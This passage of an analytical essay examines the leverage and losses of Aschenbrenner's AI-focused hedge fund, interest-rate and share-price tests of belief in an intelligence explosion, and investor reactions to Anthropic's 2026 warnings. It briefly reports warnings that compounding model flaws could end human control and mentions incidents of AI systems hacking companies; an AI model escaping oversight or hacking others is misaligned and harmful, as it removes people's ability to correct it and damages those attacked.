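| 0% | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | 4 |
| 10% | $3.60 | $3.00 | $0.60 | 6 |
| 16.75% | $3.33 | $3.00 | $0.33 | 10 |
| 25% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 | No limit |

A fall of about 17% therefore destroys 67% of the capital. The last column shows why such a fund finds it hard to wait for a recovery. After a 10% fall, it would have to sell $1.20 of its remaining $3.60 of assets to get back to four dollars of assets per dollar of capital. Selling a third of its portfolio when other investors are nervous would probably push prices down again.

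The reported leverage is hard to reconcile with other figures, however. Four times $40 billion would be $160 billion of assets, far more than the $20 billion in the June filing or the $16 billion that Citadel bought. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner's letter described holdings worth about 1.6 times the fund's capital and short positions about equal to it. On those figures, a 30% fall in the holdings would cost 48% of the capital, and an average rise of 19% in the shorted shares would bring the loss to 67%. The letter's figures fit the reported price movements better than the higher leverage estimates, which may describe only part of the portfolio or count options differently.

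The two returns Aschenbrenner gave imply the fund's gain before July. A fund that loses 67% keeps 0.33 of its value, and if it is still up 80%, it stands at 1.80 times its January value. Before the loss, it must have stood at 1.80/0.33, or 5.45 times its January value, a gain of about 445%. Rounding explains the difference from the reported 439%.

### Why $45 billion became $10 billion

The reported sizes match the returns less closely. Going from $45 billion to $10 billion is a 78% drop, but a 67% loss would have left $14.9 billion.

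Timing explains some of the gap. The monthly return is measured from the end of June, when the fund had nearly $40 billion, and the $45 billion was a peak a few days later. A 67% loss on $40 billion leaves about $13 billion. Reports of what remained were also rough. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which summarises the *Financial Times*, puts it at more than $10 billion. Withdrawals probably don't explain the gap, because the $10 billion figure appeared within a day or so of the sale.

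The larger totals may also include some borrowed money. If the fund began 2026 with $4 billion and gained 439%, it would have reached about $22 billion by the end of June without new money from investors. Hedgeweek also puts the fund's size before the crisis at more than $20 billion. Either investors added a great deal of money in the first half of the year, or not all of the $40 billion was investors' money. A 67% loss would have reduced $30 billion of capital to about the $10 billion that remained.

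The loss was therefore probably between $20 billion and $27 billion. Varun's figure of about $35 billion matches the difference between the two headline totals, but those totals may not measure the same thing.

If a lot of new money did arrive in early 2026, investors as a group could have lost money even though the fund's return for the year was positive. Someone who invested in January was up 80% at the end of July, but someone who joined at the end of June had lost two-thirds.

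### The recovery and the November letter

The fund was investing again within about a week, with what Stanciuc calls a $400 million bet. At the end of September, its largest disclosed position was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The next filing will show whether the fund kept all its shares. If it did, it lost about $275 million over that period, or less than 3% of its capital.

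On 24 November, Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter. The fund had lost 65% in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year to September, which means it had gained roughly 6% in August and September. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund had stopped borrowing and selling short and was not accepting new money for the time being. Aschenbrenner hoped to sell short again one day and might borrow again, though less than before. The *Financial Times* had already reported talks with banks and investors about a relaunch.

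The letter relies much more on AI self-improvement than the fund's early trades did. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring about three years of progress at the 2024 pace, because AI is speeding up its own development. He cites Anthropic's internal figures, including 19 hours of work by AI agents for every hour worked by a human researcher. But he concedes that AI may let researchers write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips.

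From this he forecasts that frontier labs will together have run-rate revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and that Anthropic might come close to that alone. He says professional investors expected $120 billion to $200 billion from Anthropic. One of his routes to $1 trillion is 50,000 people each spending $20 million a year on Claude. His own fund was spending about $18 million a year, but a hedge fund with billions under management can afford that more easily than most employers. Each user would also have to produce more than $20 million of value a year to justify the spending.

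In the letter, Aschenbrenner is also pessimistic about some of the companies that had gained most from AI. He argues that if AI can design chips and write their software, Nvidia's engineers and programming tools will no longer protect it from competitors, and he doubts that the company can survive for long in its present form. He predicts that more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 index could end up with limited value. He therefore prefers assets that will earn back their cost before AI makes them obsolete, or that nobody can reproduce, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

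The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as an example of how differently Silicon Valley and Wall Street see AI. It also shows that buying AI shares in general is a poor way to bet on an intelligence explosion, because an explosion might ruin chip designers, even though ordinary growth in AI should be good for them.

### A good forecast and a bad trade

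The fund sold just before the market recovered, as The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out. Its banks could demand repayment of its loans within days, although its forecast covered years. An investor who had held the same shares without borrowing could have waited for the recovery.

Strong belief can itself lead to too much borrowing. The Free Press' *how to lose 35 billion* describes Aschenbrenner as "going full Kelly", after a formula that the engineer John Kelly published in 1956 for sizing bets. The article treats this as ignoring the risk of loss, but the formula does allow for risk. For an investment with an expected yearly return *m* above the cost of borrowing, and a volatility *v*, the long-run growth rate of a fund that holds *f* dollars of it per dollar of capital is roughly:

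growth = f × m − ½ × f² × v²

The fund's long-run growth rate is highest when f = m/v², where f is the position as a multiple of capital, m is the expected annual return above the cost of borrowing, and v is the volatility. Suppose shares actually return 30% a year above the cost of borrowing, with a volatility of 50%. The best position is then 1.2 times capital, and the fund grows by about 18% a year. If the manager expects 60% instead, the formula gives a position of 2.4 times capital. At that size the long-run growth rate is zero, even though the manager was right that the shares would rise and only overestimated how fast. People who expect superintelligence within a few years are likely to expect very high returns, so under this formula they would borrow more than almost anyone else.

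The fund's earlier profits are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion for a similar reason. They came mostly from a different forecast. In a *New Yorker* passage that Varun quotes, Stephen Witt credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget, and that software companies would struggle as AI automated their work. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks his energy claims and finds that Meta ordered ten gas plants for one planned data centre, and that waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years. These were good predictions, and shares in SK Hynix and Bloom Energy rose because companies were buying memory and power.

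Aschenbrenner's predictions about self-improvement have been tested less. Anthropic's acceleration fits the first, that AI would speed up AI research. But it is still far short of a decade of progress in a year, and even Aschenbrenner now expects about three years' worth in 2027.

### Did the essay attract the money that proved it right?

The essay attracted money to the fund. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who told Goldman that he found it "provocative", invested and became an adviser. The fund's founder was 22 and had never managed money, and would have had little to show investors without the essay.

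The fund's fame probably affected share prices too. Buying shares in data-centre suppliers and betting against software companies became known as the "Leopold trade", and people who copied the fund's filings pushed up the price of its existing holdings. When shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, an analyst at a large technology fund argued against selling because "Leopold says it's fine", according to Duncan. Higher prices improved the fund's returns, which attracted more money and more imitators. In July, its fame also helped rival traders guess what it would have to sell.

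Buying a company's existing shares does not directly fund its data centres. The money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only if a higher share price lets it sell new shares or borrow on better terms. That may have mattered for small companies such as SharonAI. But the fund's disclosed holdings never reached much more than $20 billion, while the large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions a year, mostly for reasons to do with their own customers. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that the essay's ideas were already "common wisdom" inside the labs, which had been planning larger clusters before anyone outside read it.

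The essay's effect on governments is harder to measure and may have been larger. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained to Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI alongside Aschenbrenner, worried that officials who wanted to speed up AI to beat China would use the essay whether or not its author agreed with them. If the essay helped win support for more power plants or fewer restrictions on building, it would also have helped the fund's investments. But the industry was lobbying for the same things, and nobody has separated the essay's influence from that of the lobbying.

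The sale to Citadel is a rough test of whether the fund's own money had been holding up the share prices. Citadel shed more than 80% of the risk in three weeks, and the shares it sold kept rising, according to Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*. Other investors evidently wanted the shares even after Aschenbrenner's fund had sold them, although some of them may have read his essay.

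## What market prices reveal about belief in an intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner raised money mostly from people who found his forecast plausible. The US government bond market reflects a broader range of opinion, because its investors hold all kinds of views on AI and most have never read an AI company's pitch. If they expected an intelligence explosion to make nearly everyone rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and the government would have to pay higher interest rates to borrow from them.

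### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turned this reasoning into a test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define aligned transformative AI as AI that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI as AI that causes human extinction. Extra savings are worth little to people who expect to be ten times richer in a decade and nothing to people who expect to be dead. Both groups would rather spend now or borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise in either case.

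The simplest version uses an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The rate of time preference, *ρ*, measures how much less people value consumption next year than today. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, *σ*, measures how willing people are to let consumption vary from year to year in return for interest. Economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2. If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the real rate is 2%, which is close to what rich countries have seen. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the real rate would be 31%.

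Extinction risk works like a higher *ρ*, because people also discount the future for the chance that they won't be there. A small yearly risk, such as 1%, adds about one percentage point to the rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in the forum post where they first made the argument, give the extreme case of a 50% chance that everyone dies next year, with incomes otherwise unchanged. Borrowing is then attractive at any real rate below 100%, since half the time nobody has to repay.

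Nobody is certain about AI, and uncertainty weakens the effect a great deal. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1, and growth is normally 2% a year. Investors think there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in five years, after which consumption either grows by 30% a year or ends with humanity. A ten-year real bond would then pay:

| What investors expect | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 3.0% |
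| 20% chance, and it always goes well | 4.6% |
| 20% chance, and a quarter of the cases end in extinction | 4.8% |
| 20% chance, and it always ends in extinction | 5.3% |

Most of the increase comes from the 20%, and little of it depends on whether investors are hopeful or terrified. The test can therefore detect a widespread belief that AI will transform the world, but it can't show whether warnings or promises produced that belief.

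Chow and colleagues did a fuller calculation using forecasts prominent in 2022. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year by the late 2030s, and a 15% chance of causing extinction if it arrived. They calculated a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. A 50% chance within five years would have added 13 points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or the market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

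One commenter on the post doubted that bond traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. If they had never considered the idea, low rates would not show that they thought it unlikely. The usual reply is that somebody would notice the mistake and trade on it, but the believers would need a lot of money. Even at its peak, Aschenbrenner's $45 billion fund equalled about 0.14% of the $32 trillion market value of US government debt.

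The link between growth and rates is also looser in practice than in the equation. Using forecasts and bond prices from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth was one point higher, real rates were about half a point higher. But growth forecasts explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and usually less than 10%. None of the forecasts predicted growth near 30%, so applying the relationship to an intelligence explosion means extrapolating far beyond the data.

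### How growth could leave rates low

The Ramsey rule assumes people know how fast their consumption will grow. When they don't, they also save as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate by Var/(2σ²), where Var is the variance of consumption growth. With σ at 0.5, a standard deviation of ten percentage points lowers the rate by two points, enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

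New products might also weaken the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich people become, so they would still want to save.

Unequal gains further complicate the test. If AI enriches a few owners while most people lose their wages, most people have a reason to save more. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone. The economist Caleb Maresca has produced models in which interest rates rise and others in which they fall. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that a household's wealth when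 AI arrives determines how much automated labour it will control, so households compete for wealth beforehand and interest rates rise substantially. According to Blockworks, in a later paper by Maresca the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

None of these exceptions applies to the expectation of extinction, which raises real rates in every model that Chow and colleagues review. Low real rates are therefore better evidence against widespread belief in imminent extinction than against widespread belief in an AI boom.

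### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in rates instead of their level. A government bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the government repays it, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises. The paper tracks yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Its first version covered only 2023 and 2024.

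They looked at windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release, because outside experts often get to try a model early. Many windows overlapped, so they used a regression that attributes each day's change in yields to all the releases near it. To see how often chance would produce similar results, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

Yields fell around the releases by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. After an adjustment for the number of bonds tested, changes at least as large occurred around random dates about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one.

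Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 dates when the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, but showed no clear change around the other 13, when it moved later. This makes it more likely that news about AI caused the fall, but the interest-rate test predicts a rise.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. It seems unlikely that a series of improving models made investors so much gloomier about growth, or so much less worried about catastrophe.

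A drop in the perceived chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the prices of long-maturity ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-protected ones, though the result was only marginally significant. This suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

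Some economists think good news about AI could lower yields. If most of the gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, demand for safe assets will rise. Good news about AI could also lower yields by improving the government's finances. In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points.

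By that estimate, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year to produce the 0.09-point drop they cite for the 15-day window. Bond investors could therefore be responding to good news about AI without expecting anything like an intelligence explosion. But if American government debt had become safer, insurance against a default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price.

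The result also depends on which AI models a study includes. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by roughly as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so investors may care about who will profit from it, or something else may have moved markets on those dates.

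Some evidence suggests that AI releases affect bond prices, but there is only weak evidence that they do so by making investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear response to the same releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the labs.

### AI shares as insurance

Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* suggests that AI share prices may be high because people who fear losing their income to AI buy the shares as partial insurance. The shares should pay more if that happens, so people have a reason to buy them even if they don't hope to win a race.

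In the model, a typical household sets the price of public shares, while a group of AI owners holds private stakes, such as founders' shares, that the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of an "AI singularity", which increases total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

Public AI companies start with 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises their share to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large and other companies' 1.2 times as large. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times (0.75⁻⁴) as much to the household after its loss as before, so AI shares pay the most when the household most needs the money.

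The table gives some of the resulting prices, in multiples of yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that end in extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In one model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others. Extinction risk reduces this premium, because the shares are useless as insurance if nobody survives. A warning that AI will take people's jobs would therefore raise the price of AI shares, while a warning that AI will kill everyone would lower it, unless that warning also convinced people that a singularity was more likely.

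Most of the premium depends on assuming that ordinary investors end up poorer. If the household kept 80% of its share instead of half, its consumption would rise by 20% in a singularity. At a 0.5% yearly chance of that event, AI shares would then cost only about 5% more than other shares, relative to dividends, instead of 40% more. In Chen's more extreme tenfold singularity, the equation gives AI shares an infinite price unless government transfers reduce the household's loss. The model shows that insurance could explain a large premium, but it cannot measure how much of the actual premium comes from insurance.

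Chen also warns in the preface that one of the paper's results is wrong as written. The result, that households might block AI development even when the expected benefits exceed the costs, holds only if extinction risk is left out. The share prices in the table do not depend on this result.

People who buy insurance accept a low average return in exchange for protection, so the insurance explanation fits a worried office worker with an index fund better than it fits most of the AI investors whose reasons are known. Aschenbrenner, for example, talked about making 100 times his money. Much of the stock market also belongs to wealthy people who depend little on wages and so have less to insure.

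The two motives affect companies differently. An investor who wants protection from AI in general can buy shares across the whole industry and has no reason to care which lab finishes first. Buying shares as insurance can therefore make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money without increasing what any one company gains from racing.

### Why share prices are hard to interpret

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private throughout the period that Andrews and Farboodi studied, so researchers who wanted daily prices had to use the shares of chip makers and cloud companies, which are poor substitutes. Nvidia earns money from every lab that buys its chips, including those that lose to their rivals, and Aschenbrenner doubts that it would survive an intelligence explosion in its present form. Alphabet owns a frontier lab, but most of its value comes from search, advertising and cloud computing.

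Share prices also depend on interest rates. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $74 today at a discount rate of 3%, but only $39 at 10%. If expectations of explosive growth raised real rates that much, profits ten years away would have to be nearly twice as large to keep the same present value. Chow and colleagues conclude that transformative AI could raise or lower share prices, even if it goes well.

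Private companies' prices reflect the views of even fewer people. Suppose 1,000 investors value a start-up at $100 billion on average, and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $40 billion. If the company needs only five of them, it can sell shares at a valuation of about $200 billion, twice the average estimate. A high private valuation may therefore show that a few rich people expect superintelligence, without revealing much about investors in general.

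In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer growth expectations from company spending instead of market prices. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and about twice as much is forecast for 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and they use a model of the economy to infer that expected growth is high but very uncertain. Managers have more at stake than commentators, but they could overbuild even if they think rapid growth is unlikely, because they would regret building too little more than building too much. Like high share prices, the spending could also reflect ordinary profits expected from selling AI to many customers.

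### Long-term rates in late 2026

In an interview recorded in March 2026, Basil Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Rates rose considerably after that, with the 30-year Treasury yield climbing from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% on 5 October before falling to 5.23% by 25 November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%*, 2026). In September, Chinn showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February had come from real rates rather than expected inflation (*Is It Real?*, 2026).

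By mid-November, long-term real yields were at their highest in more than two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026). The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.85% at the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration*, 2026). Bond prices implied expected inflation of 2.15% a year, according to Bloomberg figures on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Subtracting expected inflation from the ten-year yield gives a real rate of about 2.7%, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022.

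The increase is in the direction Chow and colleagues predicted. Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-year example, with a quarter of cases ending in extinction, a 13% chance of transformative AI would account for all 1.1 points. But this assumes that nothing else has changed since 2022, when much has. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in October blamed a mix of improving growth, new inflationary pressures and worries about the government's finances, according to *Wall Street Expectations for Treasury Yields* (Chinn, 2026).

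AI may also raise interest rates because companies are borrowing to build data centres, as Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* argues. This could happen even if nobody expected superintelligence. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) agrees that data-centre investment pushes rates up, but says that lower housing investment was offsetting this effect for the time being.

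Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the fall in AI shares in early November to test the borrowing explanation. He reasoned that if AI construction had been driving up yields, they should have dropped when investors began to worry about restrictions on data centres. Yields barely moved, so he blamed government deficits instead. This is fair evidence against the borrowing explanation, although one week is a short test. It is weaker evidence about belief in an intelligence explosion, because the sell-off had not obviously shaken that belief.

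The main accounts imply different combinations of prices:

| What most investors expect | AI shares | Long-term real rates |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth that benefits nearly everyone | Higher or lower | Much higher |
| Extinction | Lower | Much higher |
| An AI boom that leaves most people poorer | Higher | Lower |
| Ordinary profits from AI | Higher | Slightly higher |

The third row follows from Chen's assumptions. Households that expect to lose income also value safe bonds as insurance, and a 1% yearly chance of a singularity with no extinction risk would lower the real rate by about two points. Real rates are at a two-decade high, which fits this account badly unless deficits and other pressures have hidden a fall of that size.

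The last row fits late 2026 best, since AI shares were still expensive after their fall and real rates were high only by recent standards. A mixture of the first and third beliefs could produce similar prices, because their effects on rates would partly cancel out. The bond market is much harder to reconcile with a general expectation of superintelligence by 2028, the date in Aschenbrenner's November letter. In Chow and colleagues' model, even a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, while the ten-year rate has risen by about one point.

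## Whether warnings of danger raised what investors would pay

Bond yields should rise whether people become more hopeful or more fearful about AI, so they cannot show whether investors were responding to a promise or a warning. Dated statements by named people are more useful for this. Anthropic and its staff issued two widely reported warnings in 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Several investors and analysts then said how much they thought the danger mattered to investors.

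### June 2026: a call for the option to pause

Anthropic filed its draft prospectus on Monday 1 June. That Thursday it published *When AI builds itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro.

Besides the figures on code, the post described a test of research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models propose a different next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the AI's proposal above the human's 64% of the time. The best model of the previous November had scored 51%. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the AI's proposal won only about 20% of the time.

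Later in the same post, Anthropic warned that small flaws in its models might compound as the models built their successors, until people lost control. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. It did not offer to stop alone, because it thought this would mostly change which company was ahead. In February it had dropped a promise that might have required it to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, describes the promise as a commitment never to train a system without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

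OpenAI followed on 8 June, the day it filed its own draft prospectus. It predicted that self-improving AI would arrive by March 2028 and suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. OpenAI presented the automated researcher as a goal, whereas Anthropic stressed the risk of losing control.

An investor who read Anthropic's post might well have raised their estimate of *p*, the chance of a decisive self-improvement loop. But the reason could have been the 64% figure, which would have been just as impressive without the warning.

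A pause would hurt investors by making them wait longer, which would lower *d*, the discount for waiting. Jialiang Chang, an engineer at the security firm CertiK, suggested in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement* that investors model a pause or a forced stop explicitly, and pay lower multiples for companies with weak safety controls. With the payoff formula's invented figures, a one-year pause would take about $30 billion off a company worth $600 billion, if its ordinary business carried on unchanged. An investor who gave the pause a 10% chance would subtract $3 billion, while raising *p* by one percentage point would add $60 billion.

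Few people thought the pause was even that likely. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance at zero in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and doubted that Anthropic was sincere.

### September 2026: a resignation and a 10% estimate

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to self-improving superintelligence. By Thursday the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

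Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he gave up his. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The State of AI points out that most headlines omitted Hubinger's caveat that current models posed little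 risk and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The response does not read like the second stage of a publicity campaign, although a company that had planned one would be very unlikely to admit it.

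Forlini complains that Coxon gave no specific examples or evidence. Coxon's post is therefore a better test than Anthropic's of how investors respond to a warning alone, because they could not have been reacting to a new benchmark result. The test is still imperfect, because an investor could take a researcher's fear as a sign that Anthropic had something impressive in development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that labs work with new models for weeks before the public sees them.

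### What investors and analysts said

Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* gives four reactions from that week. The most favourable to AI companies came from Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence. He argued that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments that used to have a choice about buying AI will have to buy it to defend themselves.

In the payoff formula, this raises *B*, the value of the ordinary business, but doesn't affect the long shot. A warning could therefore raise the share price without raising the payoff to racing, unless customers would buy protection only from the leading lab.

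Singh's argument works well for cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote in June that its Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Anyone responsible for such software would have good reason to pay for a model that could find further vulnerabilities before an attacker did. But no customer can buy a defence against extinction, so Hubinger's estimate helps sales much less than a demonstration of hacking does.

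Singh also said that a company wants this kind of attention during an IPO roadshow. Publicity can raise the price by bringing in buyers who would not otherwise have looked at the shares, even if nobody already interested changes their mind. But Singh was predicting how other investors would behave, which is weaker evidence than a purchase.

Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when Axios asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said the question of whether a company might end civilisation did not necessarily come up in his meetings. For investors who think this way, *p* is effectively zero and the company is worth *B*. S&P is best known for rating debt, so the investors Sarma meets may mostly be lenders, who would not share in a windfall. Shareholders may give the question more thought. Still, his answer is some evidence against the attention hazard, because people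 who have never considered an intelligence explosion have the most room to raise *p*, and the most famous warning in years had apparently not led these investors to consider one.

The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's shares. That risk lowers *s*, the chance that investors can collect. It also threatens their returns from the ordinary business, because the government would get a share of all the company's profits.

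Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed something like this. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026). In the earlier example, a scientist's warning raised a company's value from $600 billion to $750 billion, and the value of one percentage point of *w*, its chance of winning, from $12 billion to $18 billion. The table adds a chance that the government then takes half of the company without paying:

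| Chance that the government takes half | Value to existing shareholders | Value of one point of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $750bn | $18bn |
| 20% | $675bn | $16.2bn |
| 40% | $600bn | $14.4bn |
| 67% | $500bn | $12bn |

A political risk of 40% cancels the whole rise in the share price but still leaves the payoff to racing 20% higher than before the warning. Kedrosky's point is therefore a better reason to doubt that warnings raise prices than to doubt that they encourage racing.

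Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was "far less worried" about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. A failure like that would reduce *B*. The warnings in September may have drawn attention to this risk too. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in an interview broadcast by TPT that Coxon's post got wide attention partly because it followed several incidents in which AI systems hacked other companies.

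The venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the warnings might stop Anthropic's listing. On the *All-In* podcast of 11 September, he compared the company to a cigarette maker that admits its product kills but does not tell its shareholders (Duprey 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). He recalled that the regulator had made Google add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus. Anthropic later disclosed the danger among its risk factors and sold its shares above the announced price range.

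Of these five people, only Singh described a way for warnings to raise the price, and it depended on ordinary sales. None said that the danger had made an intelligence explosion seem more likely or a share in the winner more valuable. Some investors may still hold that view, since five people are a small sample and Axios was asking about worries. But the argument that fear of superintelligence increases the prize for winning is much easier to find in models of AI races than in these investors' comments.

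### The charge of doom marketing

Critics call warnings of catastrophe "doom marketing" when they think the warnings advertise how powerful a product is. Their accusations differ on whom the company is trying to persuade and what it hopes to gain.

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, says Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out smaller competitors and open-source models. Leo Fan, who founded the computing start-up Cysic, told the *Miami Herald* that a pause only a few labs could carry out would start to protect those labs from competition. Both accusations concern *w*. The company would aim its warning at governments, and investors would gain because it faced fewer rivals.

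Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, according to Kahn (2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). This is a good answer for small start-ups, but a rival just above the threshold could still find the rules harder to afford than Anthropic does.

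Regulation would also have to help Anthropic considerably to make up for the delay it caused. Under the same invented figures, a rule that delayed every lab by a year would benefit Anthropic's shareholders only if it raised the company's chance of winning by nearly three percentage points.

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, called the June proposals "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public's hostility to AI. He told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, and called this "cost-free". He is largely right about the pause, because its conditions were so hard to meet that an investor could almost ignore it. The promise Anthropic dropped in February would have bound the company much more tightly.

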